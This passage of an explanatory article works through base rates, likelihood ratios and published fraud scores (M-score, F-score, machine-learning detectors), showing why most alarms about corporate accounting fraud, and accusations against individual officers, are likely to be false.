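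ACFE's most quoted figure, that organisations lose 5% of revenue to fraud each year, is the examiners' opinion. The 2,402 cases add up to losses of about $3.4 billion, whereas applying 5% to the output of the whole world economy gives the $5.5 trillion that ACFE also publishes. Even if the 5% were exact, it would be a share of revenue, and that loss could result from fraud by one person in a thousand or one in three.

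### The red flag that most fraudsters show

Survey respondents also reported that, in 84% of cases, the perpetrator had shown at least one of the 20 behavioural warning signs listed. The most common was living beyond one's means (39%), followed by financial difficulties (29%) and an unusually close association with a vendor or customer (17%).

The 84% is the share of fraudsters who show a red flag, so it is a sensitivity. Concluding from it that an executive who shows a red flag is probably a fraudster reverses the conditional, the same mistake that doctors make with mammograms. Judging an executive by a red flag also requires the share of innocent executives who show one, and ACFE surveyed no innocent executives.

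Suppose 40% of innocent officers show at least one red flag. Among 1,000 officers, 20 of them guilty, about 17 guilty officers and 392 innocent ones would show one. Of the officers with a red flag, 4.1% would be guilty, about twice the 2% among all officers. If 84% of innocent officers showed a red flag, the same share as among guilty officers, it would carry no information about guilt.

A high share of innocent people could plausibly show at least one red flag, because the list is long and includes ordinary things such as divorce or family problems, irritability, complaints about pay and reluctance to share duties. If each of the 20 red flags appeared in 5% of innocent people, independently of the others, 64% would show at least one. The likelihood ratio would then be 1.3, and seeing at least one red flag would raise the probability of guilt from 2% to 2.6%.

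Hindsight may inflate the 84% as well. The examiners described these people after deciding they were guilty, when an expensive car or a bad temper is easier to remember as a warning. ACFE compares red flags only among perpetrators. For example, 16% of those who committed financial statement fraud had been under excessive pressure to perform, against 5% of perpetrators overall. These figures may help an investigator guess what kind of fraud a known fraudster committed, but they can't show whether a finance chief under pressure has committed any.

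### Signs with a known innocent rate

Some researchers have looked for the same signs at companies with no known fraud. *Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Beasley, Carcello and colleagues, 2010), a study for COSO, a group of accounting bodies, compared 347 companies that the SEC accused of accounting fraud between 1998 and 2007 with similar companies that it had not accused. *Executives’ “Off-The-Job” Behavior, Corporate Culture, and Financial Reporting Risk* (Davidson, Dey and Smith, 2011), a preliminary draft, used private investigators' searches to compare the chief executives of 110 fraud companies with those of 110 others.

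| Sign | Fraud companies | Comparison companies | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive has a legal record, mostly traffic offences | 20% | 5% | 4.0 |
| Company changed auditor | 26% | 12% | 2.2 |
| Auditor added explanatory wording to a clean opinion | 56% | 36% | 1.6 |
| Chief executive owns a boat, aircraft or car worth over $75,000 | 37% | 30% | 1.2 |
| Company disclosed deals with related parties | 79% | 71% | 1.1 |

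Deals with related parties, such as a director's own business, were the most common of these signs at fraud companies and the least informative. The 79% would have looked as damning as ACFE's 84% if Beasley and colleagues had published it alone.

Luxury goods are the closest item in the table to ACFE's leading red flag, but a well-paid chief executive can own a boat without living beyond their means. Davidson, Dey and Smith (2014), summarising a later version of the study under the same title, found no evidence that executives who owned such goods were more inclined to commit fraud themselves. However, other insiders at their companies committed more fraud, and unintentional errors were also more common. The researchers' explanation is that these chief executives tolerate looser controls. An AI system that treated a chief executive's yacht as evidence of guilt could therefore be right that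 there was fraud at the company but wrong about who committed it.

Legal records look more useful, but the ratio of 4 depends on about 22 chief executives with records at fraud companies and five or six at the others. Some of the comparison companies may have been hiding frauds. If a tenth of them were, and their chief executives had records as often as those at the fraud companies, the share of chief executives with records at innocent companies would be 3.3% and the likelihood ratio would be 6.

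The study's sample can also mislead. It was half fraud companies by design, so about 80% of the chief executives with a record ran fraud companies. Among companies in general, where 2.5% severely misreport, a likelihood ratio of 4 would make that share about 9%.

### Misconduct that companies find for themselves

Companies' internal records include many cases that enforcement data miss because no regulator hears about them. Soltes (2019), in *The frequency of corporate misconduct*, used confidential records from several large multinationals and found more than two substantiated cases per company per week. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Study Finds Major Corporations Engage in Wrongdoing Twice A Week* reports that the study covered three companies, which had about 96,000 employees each on average. In 2017 they averaged 128 cases each: 18 of bribery, 16 of fraud in financial reporting and accounting,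 and 94 of other kinds, such as environmental violations and abuses of workers' rights. None of the three appeared that year in the Justice Department, SEC or securities lawsuit records that Soltes checked.

Three companies that agreed to share their records are a small and perhaps unusual sample. But Soltes also used the records of a large hotline provider to estimate 124 cases a year for a company of the same size.

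At companies this large, somebody has almost always committed misconduct, so that alone is no reason to suspect the finance chief. Spread over 96,000 employees, 128 cases is about one for every 750 people, and the 16 accounting cases are one for every 6,000. The published figures break the cases down by type of misconduct but not by the rank of the people responsible. Still, if a company has ten senior officers, they would have to average more than six cases each in a single year to account for most of the 128, so most of the cases must involve people further down. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the 16 accounting cases, because a few senior people could have directed them all. The counts also don't show how many of the 16 were large enough to matter to investors.

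### Dividing a company's rate among its officers

Turning a company's rate into an officer's rate takes the share of officers who are involved when a fraud occurs:

officer's rate = company's rate × (officers involved ÷ officers at the company)

Suppose each company has ten senior officers and each fraud involves two of them. If 10% of companies are committing fraud, then 10% × 2/10 = 2% of officers are guilty. The 1,000 officers in the opening example could be the senior staff of 100 companies, with two guilty officers at each of ten companies and none at the other 90. If 2.5% of companies are committing fraud, 0.5% of officers are guilty.

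If 0.5% of officers are guilty rather than 2%, innocent officers outnumber guilty ones by 199 to 1 instead of 49 to 1, so evidence has to be about four times as strong to reach the same probability of guilt.

The same formula limits what evidence about a company can establish about a person. Suppose a system proves that someone recorded sales that never took place. The probability of fraud at the company is now 100%, but the average probability for its ten officers is only 20%, because eight of them had no part in it. Raising that 20% for a particular officer takes evidence that links the officer to the entries, such as an approval or an instruction to backdate a contract, rather than more proof that the sales were fictitious.

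Ten officers is an assumption about a typical large company. Both rates double if there are five senior officers and the same two are involved, and halve if there are twenty. The divisor should be the number of people the system could accuse, so dividing by ten is wrong if it reviews only the chief executive and the finance chief.

### How many officers take part, and which ones

Enforcement records allow a check on the assumption of two officers per fraud. The SEC named individuals in 342 of the 347 cases that Beasley and colleagues studied. It named the chief executive in 246 of them, the finance chief in 222, the chief operating officer in 35, the controller (the head of accounting) in 115 and other vice presidents in 129. That adds up to 747 officers, or 2.2 per case.

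The match with the assumed two is partly luck. The sum counts each type of post once per case, so a case that named three vice presidents adds only one. But a controller may not be among a large company's ten most senior officers, and leaving controllers out lowers the average to 1.8. The median company in the study had assets of $93 million, far below the $750 million minimum in the Andersen sample, and small companies presumably have smaller management teams.

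Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The consequences to managers for financial misrepresentation*, tracked 2,206 people held responsible in 788 SEC and Justice Department actions between 1978 and 2006, or 2.8 people per action. If all had been among their companies' ten senior officers, the two rates would be 2.8% and 0.7%. Some were probably more junior, which would bring the rates closer to 2% and 0.5%.

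An average over ten officers hides large differences between posts, though. The SEC named the chief executive in 72% of the cases and the finance chief in 65%. Each of the other eight senior officers, if they shared the remaining mentions equally, would have appeared in about 10%. Multiplying these shares by the rates for companies gives:

| Officer | Share of fraud cases naming the officer | Officer's rate if 10% of companies commit fraud | Officer's rate if 2.5% do |
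|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 72% | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| Finance chief | 65% | 6.5% | 1.6% |
| Each of eight others | 10% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Average of the ten | 22% | 2.2% | 0.5% |

For a senior officer whose position is unknown, 2% and 0.5% are sensible working values. They are too low for a chief executive or chief financial officer and too high for a head of marketing.

The higher rates for top executives are probably overestimates. Beasley and colleagues counted everyone the SEC named, including people it accused only of lesser violations, and most of those named neither admitted nor denied anything. The SEC may also pursue top executives more readily than their subordinates. No one knows whether undetected frauds involve the same posts. The table also applies shares from SEC accounting cases to the 10% estimate, which includes other kinds of securities fraud.

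Guilt also clusters within companies. The SEC named the chief executive, the finance chief or both in 305 cases, which means it named both in 163. When it named the finance chief, it also named the chief executive 73% of the time. If a system has strong evidence against a finance chief, telling the chief executive is unsafe, even though few chief executives overall are guilty.

### Fraud under way and fraud begun this year

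The 2% and 0.5% describe officers who are involved in a fraud that is already under way. Far fewer start one in any given year, because most frauds run for longer than that. If the rate is steady,

share under way = share starting each year × average duration in years

The frauds that Beasley and colleagues studied lasted 31.4 months on average, or about 2.6 years. If 2% of officers are involved in a fraud at any one time, about 0.8% become involved each year; at 0.5%, the yearly figure is about 0.2%. The calculation uses the average rather than the 24-month median because a few very long frauds add a lot to the number under way. These durations are for frauds that the SEC caught. If hidden frauds last longer, fewer begin each year than this calculation suggests.

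The right base rate depends on whether the system has reviewed the company before. A first review could find a fraud that began years ago, so the base rate should include all frauds under way. When the system reviews the same company every quarter, the base rate for officers it has already cleared is much lower. In the opening example, the first review leaves 884 officers without an alarm, two of them guilty. Fewer than two more would be expected to join a fraud over the next quarter, so the second review of this group starts from a base rate of about 0.4% instead of 2%. If the system ran every week, each new alarm would be even less believable unless the system had found new evidence.

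Soltes's 128 cases are a count for one year, while Dyck and colleagues used the Andersen collapse to estimate the share of companies with misconduct under way. The two are easy to mix up, but comparing them directly would be like comparing the number of people who catch a cold in a year with the number who have one today.

### Choosing a comparison group without counting evidence twice

Some data cover groups narrower than "officers of large companies". In the COSO study, half the fraud companies with a known stock listing traded on NASDAQ, compared with 24% of all public companies. A NASDAQ company was therefore about twice as likely as the average public company to become an SEC fraud case. If the same were true of hidden fraud, the 2% rate for officers would rise to about 4% at NASDAQ companies.

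By the same calculation, companies on bulletin boards and other small over-the-counter markets had less than half the average rate. But those companies attract few analysts and little press coverage, so the low figure may only mean that fewer people were looking. A group's rate of caught fraud indicates its base rate only if fraud in that group is about as likely to be detected as fraud elsewhere.

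A fact used to define the comparison group can't count again as evidence. For example, a change of auditor has a likelihood ratio of 2.2. Starting from 10% of companies, the change raises the probability of fraud at the company to about 19%, and the average officer's probability from 2% to 3.9%. Choosing "officers of companies that have just changed auditor" as the comparison group gives the same 3.9%. But if the system then lists the change of auditor among its reasons for suspicion, and the reader applies the ratio of 2.2 again, the officer's probability rises to 6.9% even though there is no new evidence.

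Davidson and colleagues matched each fraud company with a comparison company in the same broad industry that had a similar estimated risk of fraud, based on size, debt, share performance, the chief executive's age and a few other measures. Because the two groups were alike in these respects, the likelihood ratio of 4 for a legal record mostly excludes the effects of these factors. A reader could therefore take a base rate for companies of a given industry and size, if one existed, and multiply it by 4 without counting industry or size twice.

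The detector's error rates have to come from the same group as the base rate. Suppose a system catches 90% of guilty officers and wrongly flags 10% of innocent ones overall. At companies that have just changed auditor, it wrongly flags 30% of innocent officers because the change itself counts toward a flag. Its likelihood ratio at those companies is therefore 3 instead of 9. With a base rate of 3.9%, the probability of guilt after an alarm is about 11%. Using the overall false-alarm rate would give 27%.

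It can be hard to tell which facts in the records led an AI system to suspect an officer. It is therefore safest to define the comparison group by facts that someone chose before the review and kept out of the system's reasoning, such as the officer's post or the company's size. Someone who chooses the group only after the alarm can almost always find a narrow group that makes the accusation look likely, and another that makes it look absurd.

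## What error rates accounting fraud scores have

Alarms from the detector in the opening example have a likelihood ratio of 9. The two best-known published scores for accounting fraud have ratios of roughly 2 to 4 at their usual cutoffs, and they rate companies rather than individual officers. An AI system that reads a company's internal records has far more information than these formulas use. But researchers have been measuring the formulas' errors for more than twenty years, and the same problems arise in testing any newer detector.

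### The M-score

The accounting professor Messod Beneish published the M-score in 1999 in *The Detection of Earnings Manipulation*. The score combines eight measures from a company's accounts, seven of which compare this year with last year. Beneish chose measures that capture either the distortions that manipulation leaves in the accounts or the conditions that might tempt a company to manipulate them. The score is the sum of the measures, each multiplied by its weight, minus 4.840.

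The table does this for Kangmei Pharmaceutical, a Chinese company whose accounts were fraudulent from 2016 to 2018. The weights and the 2017 figures come from Beneish's (2023) slides, *Perspectives on Fraud Prediction Research*.

| Measure | Weight | Kangmei, 2017 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days taken to collect sales, this year ÷ last year | 0.920 | 1.986 | 1.827 |
| Gross margin, last year ÷ this year | 0.528 | 1.169 | 0.617 |
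| Share of assets that are hard to value, this year ÷ last year | 0.404 | 1.285 | 0.519 |
| Sales, this year ÷ last year | 0.892 | 0.812 | 0.724 |
| Depreciation rate, last year ÷ this year | 0.115 | 1.468 | 0.169 |
| Overheads as a share of sales, this year ÷ last year | −0.172 | 1.602 | −0.276 |
| Accruals (profit not yet received in cash) ÷ total assets | 4.679 | 0.108 | 0.505 |
| Debts as a share of assets, this year ÷ last year | −0.327 | 1.087 | −0.355 |
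| Constant | | | −4.840 |
| M-score | | | −1.109 |

The formula flags Kangmei under the slides' cutoff of −1.78, mainly because the company took twice as long to collect payment for its sales as it had the year before. Such a delay can be a sign that some of the sales never happened.

The minus sign on overheads is correct, even though rising overheads are usually bad news. With a plus sign, Kangmei's figures would give −0.558 instead of the −1.109 on Beneish's slide.

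A guide from CFA Institute, the professional body for investment analysts, explains how to convert the score into a probability using the bell curve, a method called probit. A score of −1.109 corresponds to a 13.4% probability of manipulation, and the cutoff of −1.78 to about 3.8%. Some companies are therefore labeled likely manipulators even though their estimated probability of manipulation is below 4%. That cutoff makes sense if missing a manipulator is far worse than a false alarm, but "likely manipulator" is a misleading name for such a company.

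The slides also give Kangmei an "odds ratio" of 19.37 to 1, and Kelley School of Business' *Beneish M-Score Calculator*, a free web page, reports the same kind of figure for any company. The slides' figures match the estimated probability of manipulation divided by about 0.69%, which is apparently an average company's chance of being a manipulator. Kangmei's estimated chance was 13.4%, about 19 times the average, but someone could easily misread the ratio as a 95% chance that it was guilty.

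### Why honest growth sets it off

A company with no accruals and no change from one year to the next would have an M-score of −2.48, which is 0.70 below the cutoff of −1.78. Sales growth of 40% adds 0.36 and accruals equal to 8% of assets add 0.37, so an honest company with both would be flagged even if nothing else changed. Many guides to the M-score use a lower cutoff of −2.22, which the same company would exceed with sales growth of 30% and no accruals.

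The choice of cutoff also decides several of the well-known frauds on Beneish's slides:

| Company and year | M-score | Flagged at −1.78 | Flagged at −2.22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satyam (Indian software), 2007 | 0.703 | Yes | Yes |
| Kangmei, 2017 | −1.109 | Yes | Yes |
| Wirecard (German payments), 2017 | −1.161 | Yes | Yes |
| Satyam, 2008 | −1.835 | No | Yes |
| Carillion (British construction), 2016 | −2.113 | No | Yes |
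| WorldCom (US telecoms), 2001 | −2.654 | No | No |

WorldCom scored lower than the imaginary company where nothing changed. It was disguising ordinary running costs as investments, but its sales were falling and it was collecting payments from customers faster, so the formula rated it as unusually safe. Beneish picked these companies to show the formula's successes and failures, so the table can't be used to estimate how often the formula works.

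### How often the M-score errs

In the 1999 study, the formula identified about half of the manipulators before the public knew about them. Dyck and colleagues cite a later test in which it caught 71% of the most important scandals. According to a news item from Indiana University's Kelley School of Business, where Beneish teaches, newer models nearly doubled the M-score's success rate. Since those models catch about 70% of frauds, the M-score's sensitivity in that comparison must have been between 35% and 40%.

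Beneish puts the formula's overall accuracy at about 83%. Nearly all companies in such tests are innocent, so the share of innocent companies cleared must also be about 83%, which makes the false-alarm rate about 17%. The likelihood ratio is then between about 2 and 4, depending on which sensitivity is right.

The false-alarm rate can be much higher in a different group of companies. The M-score flagged about 60% of the large US companies that Dyck and colleagues studied. Even if 10% of them were committing fraud and the formula caught every one, it would also have flagged 56% of the innocent companies, for a likelihood ratio of at most 1.8. This may be partly because the sample includes banks, which have no gross margin in the usual sense and don't wait for customers to pay for goods. Beneish did not design the formula for them. The boom of the late 1990s may also have contributed, because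 many honest companies were growing fast and fast growth raises the score.

*Predicting financial statement manipulation in South Africa*, a 2023 comparison of the M-score and the F-score, re-estimated both formulas on local data to see whether that improved them. Re-estimating is sensible before using a formula abroad, but the study had only 23 manipulators, so catching one more or one fewer changes the sensitivity by over four percentage points.

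### The F-score

The second well-known formula uses a much larger set of cases. Dechow, Ge and colleagues (2011), in *Predicting Material Accounting Misstatements*, went through 2,190 SEC accounting releases from 1982 to 2005 and found 676 companies that had misstated at least one set of accounts. They then compared the years in which companies overstated earnings with the records of other US public companies from 1979 to 2002. The simplest version of their formula has seven inputs:

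predicted value = −7.893 + 0.790 × accruals + 2.518 × change in receivables + 1.191 × change in inventory + 1.979 × soft assets + 0.171 × change in cash sales − 0.932 × change in return on assets + 1.029 × issuance

Soft assets are the fraction of assets that are neither cash nor property and equipment. Issuance is 1 if the company sold shares or took on long-term debt that year and 0 otherwise. For Enron in 2000, the predicted value is −4.575, which the logistic function converts to a 1.02% probability of misstatement. Dividing that by 0.37%, the average rate of misstatement in the data, gives an F-score of 2.76.

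An F-score of 1 means that a company has the average risk, and Enron's score means that it had 2.76 times the average. Dechow and colleagues class anything above 2.45 as high risk, yet Enron's score corresponds to a probability of only about 1 in 98. That probability covers only misstatements that led to an SEC action. If the true base rate was 2.5% and hidden misstatements look like the ones the SEC caught, Enron's probability would be about 6.6%.

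Dechow and colleagues report the errors at several cutoffs, from which the likelihood ratios follow:

| F-score above | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 ("above normal risk") | 68.6% | 36.3% | 1.9 |
| 1.40 (the top fifth of companies) | 51.0% | 19.9% | 2.6 |
| 1.85 ("substantial risk") | 32.6% | 10% | 3.3 |
| 2.45 ("high risk") | 18.8% | 5% | 3.8 |

Raising the cutoff from 1.00 to 2.45 doubles the likelihood ratio, but the formula then misses four misstatements out of five.

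Soft assets and issuance influence the F-score most, and neither is suspicious by itself. About 82% of companies issue shares or debt in any year. If a company is otherwise average, moving its soft assets from the bottom quarter of companies to the top quarter raises its F-score from 0.49 to 1.08, enough to cross the lowest cutoff. Many honest businesses that own little property would be in that position.

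As with the M-score, the share of companies flagged depends on which companies are scored. A cutoff of 1.40 flags 20% of the companies in Dechow and colleagues' data but about 40% of the large companies in the Andersen study.

An AI system that calculates both scores shouldn't treat their alarms as independent, because both formulas use receivables, sales growth and accruals. An honest company that grows quickly and lets its customers pay later can easily set off both.

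### Are the false alarms really false?

Some of the companies that count as false alarms in these tests were misreporting without being caught, as Dechow and colleagues note. The average F-score of misstating companies was already about 1.5 in the three years before the misstatement, compared with 1.9 during it and about 1.0 afterwards. The researchers suggest that many of these companies were stretching the accounting rules before they broke them, and that other flagged companies may have been doing the same.

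Undetected misstatements greatly affect how many alarms are correct but have little effect on the error rates. At a cutoff of 1.00, the formula flagged 339 of the 494 company-years (one company in one year) with known misstatements and 48,282 of the other 132,967. If the SEC caught only a third of misstatements, another 988 would be among those other company-years. If the formula flagged them at the same rate, the number of correct alarms would triple to about 1,017, while the false-alarm rate would fall only from 36.3% to 36.1%. Even if 10% of all company-years contained misstatements, the false-alarm rate would be about 33%, and the likelihood ratio would rise only from 1.9 to 2.1.

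This assumes that hidden misstatements resemble the ones the SEC pursued, which may be wrong. Dechow and colleagues note that the SEC may prefer cases where the share price collapsed after the misstatement came out, because investors' losses are then easier to identify. A formula trained on these cases is therefore partly predicting which cases the SEC chooses to pursue.

The error rates may also be too favourable because Dechow and colleagues measured them on the same companies they used to choose the formula's weights, and formulas usually do worse on new data. In a later comparison, the F-score's method had an AUC of about 0.67 on years not used to fit it, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The rates in the table fit an AUC closer to 0.72.

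### Machine learning, and a mistake in the test

That comparison came from a much-discussed attempt to beat the F-score, which Bao and co-authors summarised in *Introducing Machine Learning to Corporate Fraud Detection* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020). They gave a machine-learning model 28 raw figures from each company's accounts instead of ratios chosen by accountants. The model combines many simple decision trees. Because fraud is rare, they randomly left out most of the honest companies when training it, so that the fraudulent ones would carry enough weight.

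The model was trained on earlier years and tested on 2003 to 2008, flagging the 1% of companies with the highest scores each year. The test had a realistic share of fraud, with about 0.7% of the company-years in the full dataset involving a known case. Of roughly 360 flags, 16 were correct, compared with 9 for the F-score's method.

*Critique of an Article on Machine Learning* (Walker, 2021) reran the published code and found a problem with frauds that lasted several years. If a company was committing fraud in both the training years and the test years, a flexible model can learn to recognise the company instead of the fraud. Bao and co-authors had described a fix, which was to relabel such companies as honest in the training data. But 17 of the 413 cases had a gap in the data, and each of these carried two identification numbers, as if it were two frauds, so the fix missed them. One was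 the car-parts maker Delphi, whose accounts were fraudulent from 2000 to 2004. The model was trained on Delphi as a known fraud and then flagged it in the test.

Those 17 cases accounted for 10 of the 16 correct flags. When Walker restored the original identification numbers, the correct flags fell to 9, and precision fell from 4.5% to 2.5%. The published precision for the F-score's method was 2.63%.

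Bao, Ke and colleagues defended their results in *A Response to “Critique of an Article on Machine Learning”*, then published a correction a year later. According to *Journal of Accounting Research's Report* (2023), which quotes the correction, they acknowledged that an error had left in the training data about 10% of the frauds that spanned both periods, "which in turn helped model performance". The corrected count is 10 correct flags, against 8 for the older method. Gow (2022) argues in *Should Bao et al. (2020) be retracted?* that this overturns the article's central result and that the journal should retract the article, perhaps while publishing a corrected version. Walker puts the corrected count at 8 for each method.

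With so few correct flags, a difference of two could easily be due to chance. This test found no clear advantage for machine learning over the F-score, but it doesn't show that machine learning is worse.

Gow also raises a more basic problem with timing. An early version of the article put the average delay between a fraud and the SEC's release about it at five years, but the published version left only two years between the training data and the test. The model could therefore learn from frauds that nobody had yet exposed at the time of its predictions, which a company using it in real life couldn't do.

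Walker's doctoral dissertation, *Machine Learning and Corporate Fraud Detection* (2021), made a wider comparison that included a more popular machine-learning method and a large set of financial ratios. The F-score still performed well. Among the highest-risk companies, ranking by sales growth alone did about as well as the complicated methods.

Newer work reports better results. In *Predicting Material Misstatements Using Machine Learning*, Parker, Jiang and colleagues combine raw accounting data with information about the audit and update their model as new data arrive. They report beating the standard benchmarks when predicting misstatements one and two years ahead. In *Catch me if you can*, Chakrabarty, Moulton and colleagues (2025) combine the F-score with a check based on Benford's Law, the regularity that numbers in many real datasets begin with 1 far more often than with 9. They find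 that this combination was the most accurate method they tested. These may be real improvements, but the benchmarks are weak, and a detector that beats them can still be wrong about nearly every company it flags.

### Why AUC hides the false alarms

Most of these studies compare detectors by their AUC, which can reveal little about how many frauds a detector catches among the companies it ranks highest. In the correction to the Bao article, the model's AUC hardly changed, from 0.725 to 0.7228, but its correct flags among the top 1% of companies fell from 16 to 10. Its AUC was still 7.7% better than that of the F-score's method, but on a measure that rewards ranking real frauds near the top of the list, it went from 75% better to 13% worse.

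The reason is that AUC covers every possible cutoff, including ones that nobody would use. Suppose the scores of guilty and innocent companies follow bell curves of equal width. A detector with an AUC of 0.725 then offers choices like these:

| Innocent companies flagged | Guilty companies caught | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 6.9 |
| 10% | 33% | 3.3 |
| 40% | 72% | 1.8 |

AUC gives the same weight to performance between false-alarm rates of 60% and 70% as between 0% and 10%. Someone deciding whether to accuse an officer cares only about performance at very low false-alarm rates. Two detectors can have the same AUC even if one is much better at those rates.

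AUC also doesn't depend on the base rate. It always compares one guilty company with one innocent company, so it is the same whether fraud affects half of all companies or one in 200.

### Detectors that read text, and artificial test sets

Formulas use only the numbers in a company's filings, but researchers have also tried to use the words. In a 2020 study, Brown, Crowley and Elliott used the topics that companies discuss in their reports to detect misreporting. Beneish puts the false-alarm rate of that approach at 49%.

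A language model can read the same reports in more detail, along with contracts and emails. To judge a published accuracy figure for such a model, readers need to know what share of the test cases were fraudulent. Many tests use equal numbers of fraudulent and honest companies, because frauds are scarce and a balanced set is convenient. Walker warns in a dissertation that conclusions from a half-and-half sample can be very different from what happens when the real rate is about 1 in 200. With the error rates of the opening example, 90% of alarms would be right in a half-and-half test, but only about 4% would be right at a fraud rate of 1 in 200.

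A test set that isn't evenly split can also be unrepresentative. *Is machine learning really effective in detecting corporate fraud?* (2025) tested nine machine-learning models on 48,746 yearly records of Chinese companies, of which 6,790 (14%) were fraudulent. That share is about twenty times the share in the US data that Bao and co-authors used. An alarm with a likelihood ratio of 5 would be right 45% of the time at the Chinese rate of fraud and 3% of the time at the US rate.

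Sensitivity and the false-alarm rate carry over from a balanced test better than precision does, provided that the honest companies in the test are typical, which they often aren't. Matching each fraud with a similar honest company makes the two harder to tell apart than they would be in practice, while choosing obviously healthy companies makes it easier.

Language models also have a version of the Delphi problem, because their training text includes years of news about Enron and Wirecard. A model that flags fraud in those companies' old accounts may be drawing on that coverage rather than on the accounts. Removing the company's name helps, but a model may still identify the business from its description or figures. The safest test uses filings from after the model's training data ends. However, it can take years to learn which of those companies were committing fraud, and fewer of them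 will ever be identified because of the recent drop in SEC cases.

### What the false alarms cost

Whether a fraud detector is worth using depends on how much each kind of error costs, as well as how often it occurs. Beneish and Vorst (2021), in *The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors*, compared seven models, including the M-score and the F-score, by estimating these costs separately for auditors, investors and regulators. Recent models caught more frauds only by raising more false alarms, and even the best raised more than 100 false alarms for each correct alarm.

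Beneish's slides compare what a fraud model saves auditors with what it costs them. The data, from 1979 to 2016, contain about 310 companies that committed fraud and about 136,000 observations without fraud. A model that catches 70% of the frauds and wrongly flags 40% of the rest produces 217 correct alarms and 54,400 false ones, or about 250 false alarms for each correct one. Catching a fraud saves the auditor $156 million on average and each false alarm costs it $1.2 million, so the total saving is about $34 billion and the total cost about $65 billion.

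The ratio of 250 counts each guilty company once but counts an honest company once for every year it is flagged. The 136,000 must be yearly records, because it is far too large to be a number of companies. If frauds last two years on average, as they did in Bao and co-authors' data, counting both groups by year would roughly halve the ratio. The auditor would still lose money, because it pays for every false alarm but saves the cost of a fraud only once.

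The averages also depend heavily on a few very large frauds. At average costs, an auditor could afford 130 false alarms for each fraud caught. At the median costs to the auditor, $6.5 million for a fraud and $0.3 million for a false alarm, it could afford only about 22.

Beneish and Vorst reach a different verdict for each user:

- **Auditors:** All seven models cost more than they save, even when the auditor uses them only on companies that are especially likely to misreport.
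- **Investors:** The M-score brings a net benefit, and so does the F-score at higher cutoffs. The other models pay only among the riskiest companies.
- **Regulators:** Several models are worth using, because a regulator can open only a limited number of investigations and a wrongly suspected company loses relatively little market value.

Auditors and investors differ because an investor who wrongly suspects an honest company can buy shares in another one, while an auditor has to do extra work or risk losing the client. The result for regulators is harder to apply to an accusation against an officer. Beneish and Vorst estimated the harm to a falsely accused company from cases in which the SEC refused a freedom-of-information request. Such a refusal can hint that an investigation is under way, but it does much less damage than a report naming the finance chief.

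Beneish invented the M-score, the model that did best for investors, and so has an interest in the comparison. The slides include a letter from Beneish to a journal's editors that praises the M-score's twenty-year record and objects to another article calling rival models the best available. The ranking would be more convincing if it came from researchers with no model of their own. The finding about auditors is easier to believe, because it counts against the M-score too. Beneish, who also consulted for Arthur Andersen, says that the formula flagged Enron before its collapse, but that accounting firms' lawyers resisted using such models because false alarms created legal risk. Attempts to make the M-score catch more frauds always produced more false alarms.

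### The case for a cheap first screen

Dechow and colleagues accept that their formula is wrong about most of the companies it flags, but defend it as a first screen for companies worth a closer look. With a cutoff of 1.00, an investigator would examine 36% of companies and find 69% of the known misstatements. The formula takes almost no effort to calculate, so a false alarm wastes only the effort spent on the check that follows.

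They estimate when this is worthwhile by assuming that each investigation costs $1 and always uncovers any misstatement. At a cutoff of 1.00, the investigator examines 48,621 company-years to find 339 misstatements, or about 143 for each one found. They conclude that the cutoff is worth using if a missed misstatement costs at least $143, and that if it costs more than about $250, the investigator should examine every company.

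Those figures are averages, but the cutoff should depend on the cost of finding each extra misstatement. Lowering it from 1.40 to 1.00 adds 21,929 investigations and finds 87 more misstatements, which cost $252 each to find. Investigating everyone adds 84,840 more and finds the last 155, which cost $547 each. If a missed misstatement costs $200, a cutoff of 1.00 looks worthwhile on average, but the investigator would do better to stop at 1.40.

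By the same reasoning, an AI system that uses one of these scores only to decide which accounts to read closely can tolerate a hundred false alarms for each correct alarm, but no published score is accurate enough on its own to justify emailing the audit committee.

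## Computing how many alarms are right

About one in a hundred alarms from accounting-fraud models is right by the usual way of counting. A Kelley School of Business news item on Beneish's research gives the example of 10,000 listed companies, about 60 of which are committing fraud. The newer models catch 42 of the 60 and wrongly flag 3,976 of the 9,940 honest companies, so 42 of the 4,018 alarms, or 1.0%, are right. An investigator who checked one flagged company every working day would take 16 years to check them all and would find a fraud about every four and a half months.

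The 1% would change with a different base rate or a better detector. The calculation also counts every company without a known fraud as honest, so some of the 3,976 "false" alarms may have flagged frauds that nobody has found.

### Three detectors at five base rates

The table shows the precision of three detectors. The first has the error rates of the newer models in the Kelley example, and the second is the detector from the opening example of 1,000 officers. The third is far better than the M-score or the F-score.

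| Base rate | Where a rate like this applies | 70% sensitivity, 40% false alarms | 90% sensitivity, 10% false alarms | 99% sensitivity, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | A very rare offence | 0.2% | 0.9% | 9% |
| 0.6% | Known frauds, as in the Kelley example | 1% | 5% | 37% |
| 2.5% | Severe misreporting at large companies | 4% | 19% | 72% |
| 10% | Alleged securities fraud at large companies | 16% | 50% | 92% |
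| 41% | Any misreporting beyond clerical error | 55% | 86% | 99% |

The claim that most fraud alarms are false is correct for rare, serious fraud and the kinds of detector that researchers have published. It is wrong for misreporting in the broadest sense, where even the weakest of the three detectors is right more often than not. It is also wrong for severe misreporting if the detector is as good as the third one. Half of a detector's alarms are right when the base rate equals

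*f* / (*s* + *f*)

where *s* is sensitivity and *f* is the false-alarm rate. That break-even base rate is 36% for the first detector, 10% for the second and 1% for the third.

High precision can come from the base rate instead of the detector. If 41% of companies misreport, flagging companies at random would be right 41% of the time, and the weakest detector raises that only to 55%. The detector's alarm is also a much weaker accusation, because many of the 41% have misstated something that hardly matters to investors.

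The table assumes that each detector has the same error rates in every row, which probably overstates how well the detectors do in the bottom row. Minor misstatements and honest errors are harder to detect than deliberate fraud. In *Financial misstatement detection*, Zavitsanos, Mavroeidis and colleagues (2021) trained the same kind of model on the text of annual reports with two sets of labels. It was better at finding the mostly intentional misstatements in SEC releases than the cases in a restatement database, which also include accounting errors.

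These figures are also for companies. If half of the flagged companies are guilty, then about 10% of their senior officers and about 33% of their finance chiefs are guilty, based on the shares used earlier for officers.

### Why cutting false alarms helps more than catching more frauds

A developer could try to improve the models in the Kelley example by catching more of the 60 frauds or by flagging fewer honest companies:

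| Change to the detector | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
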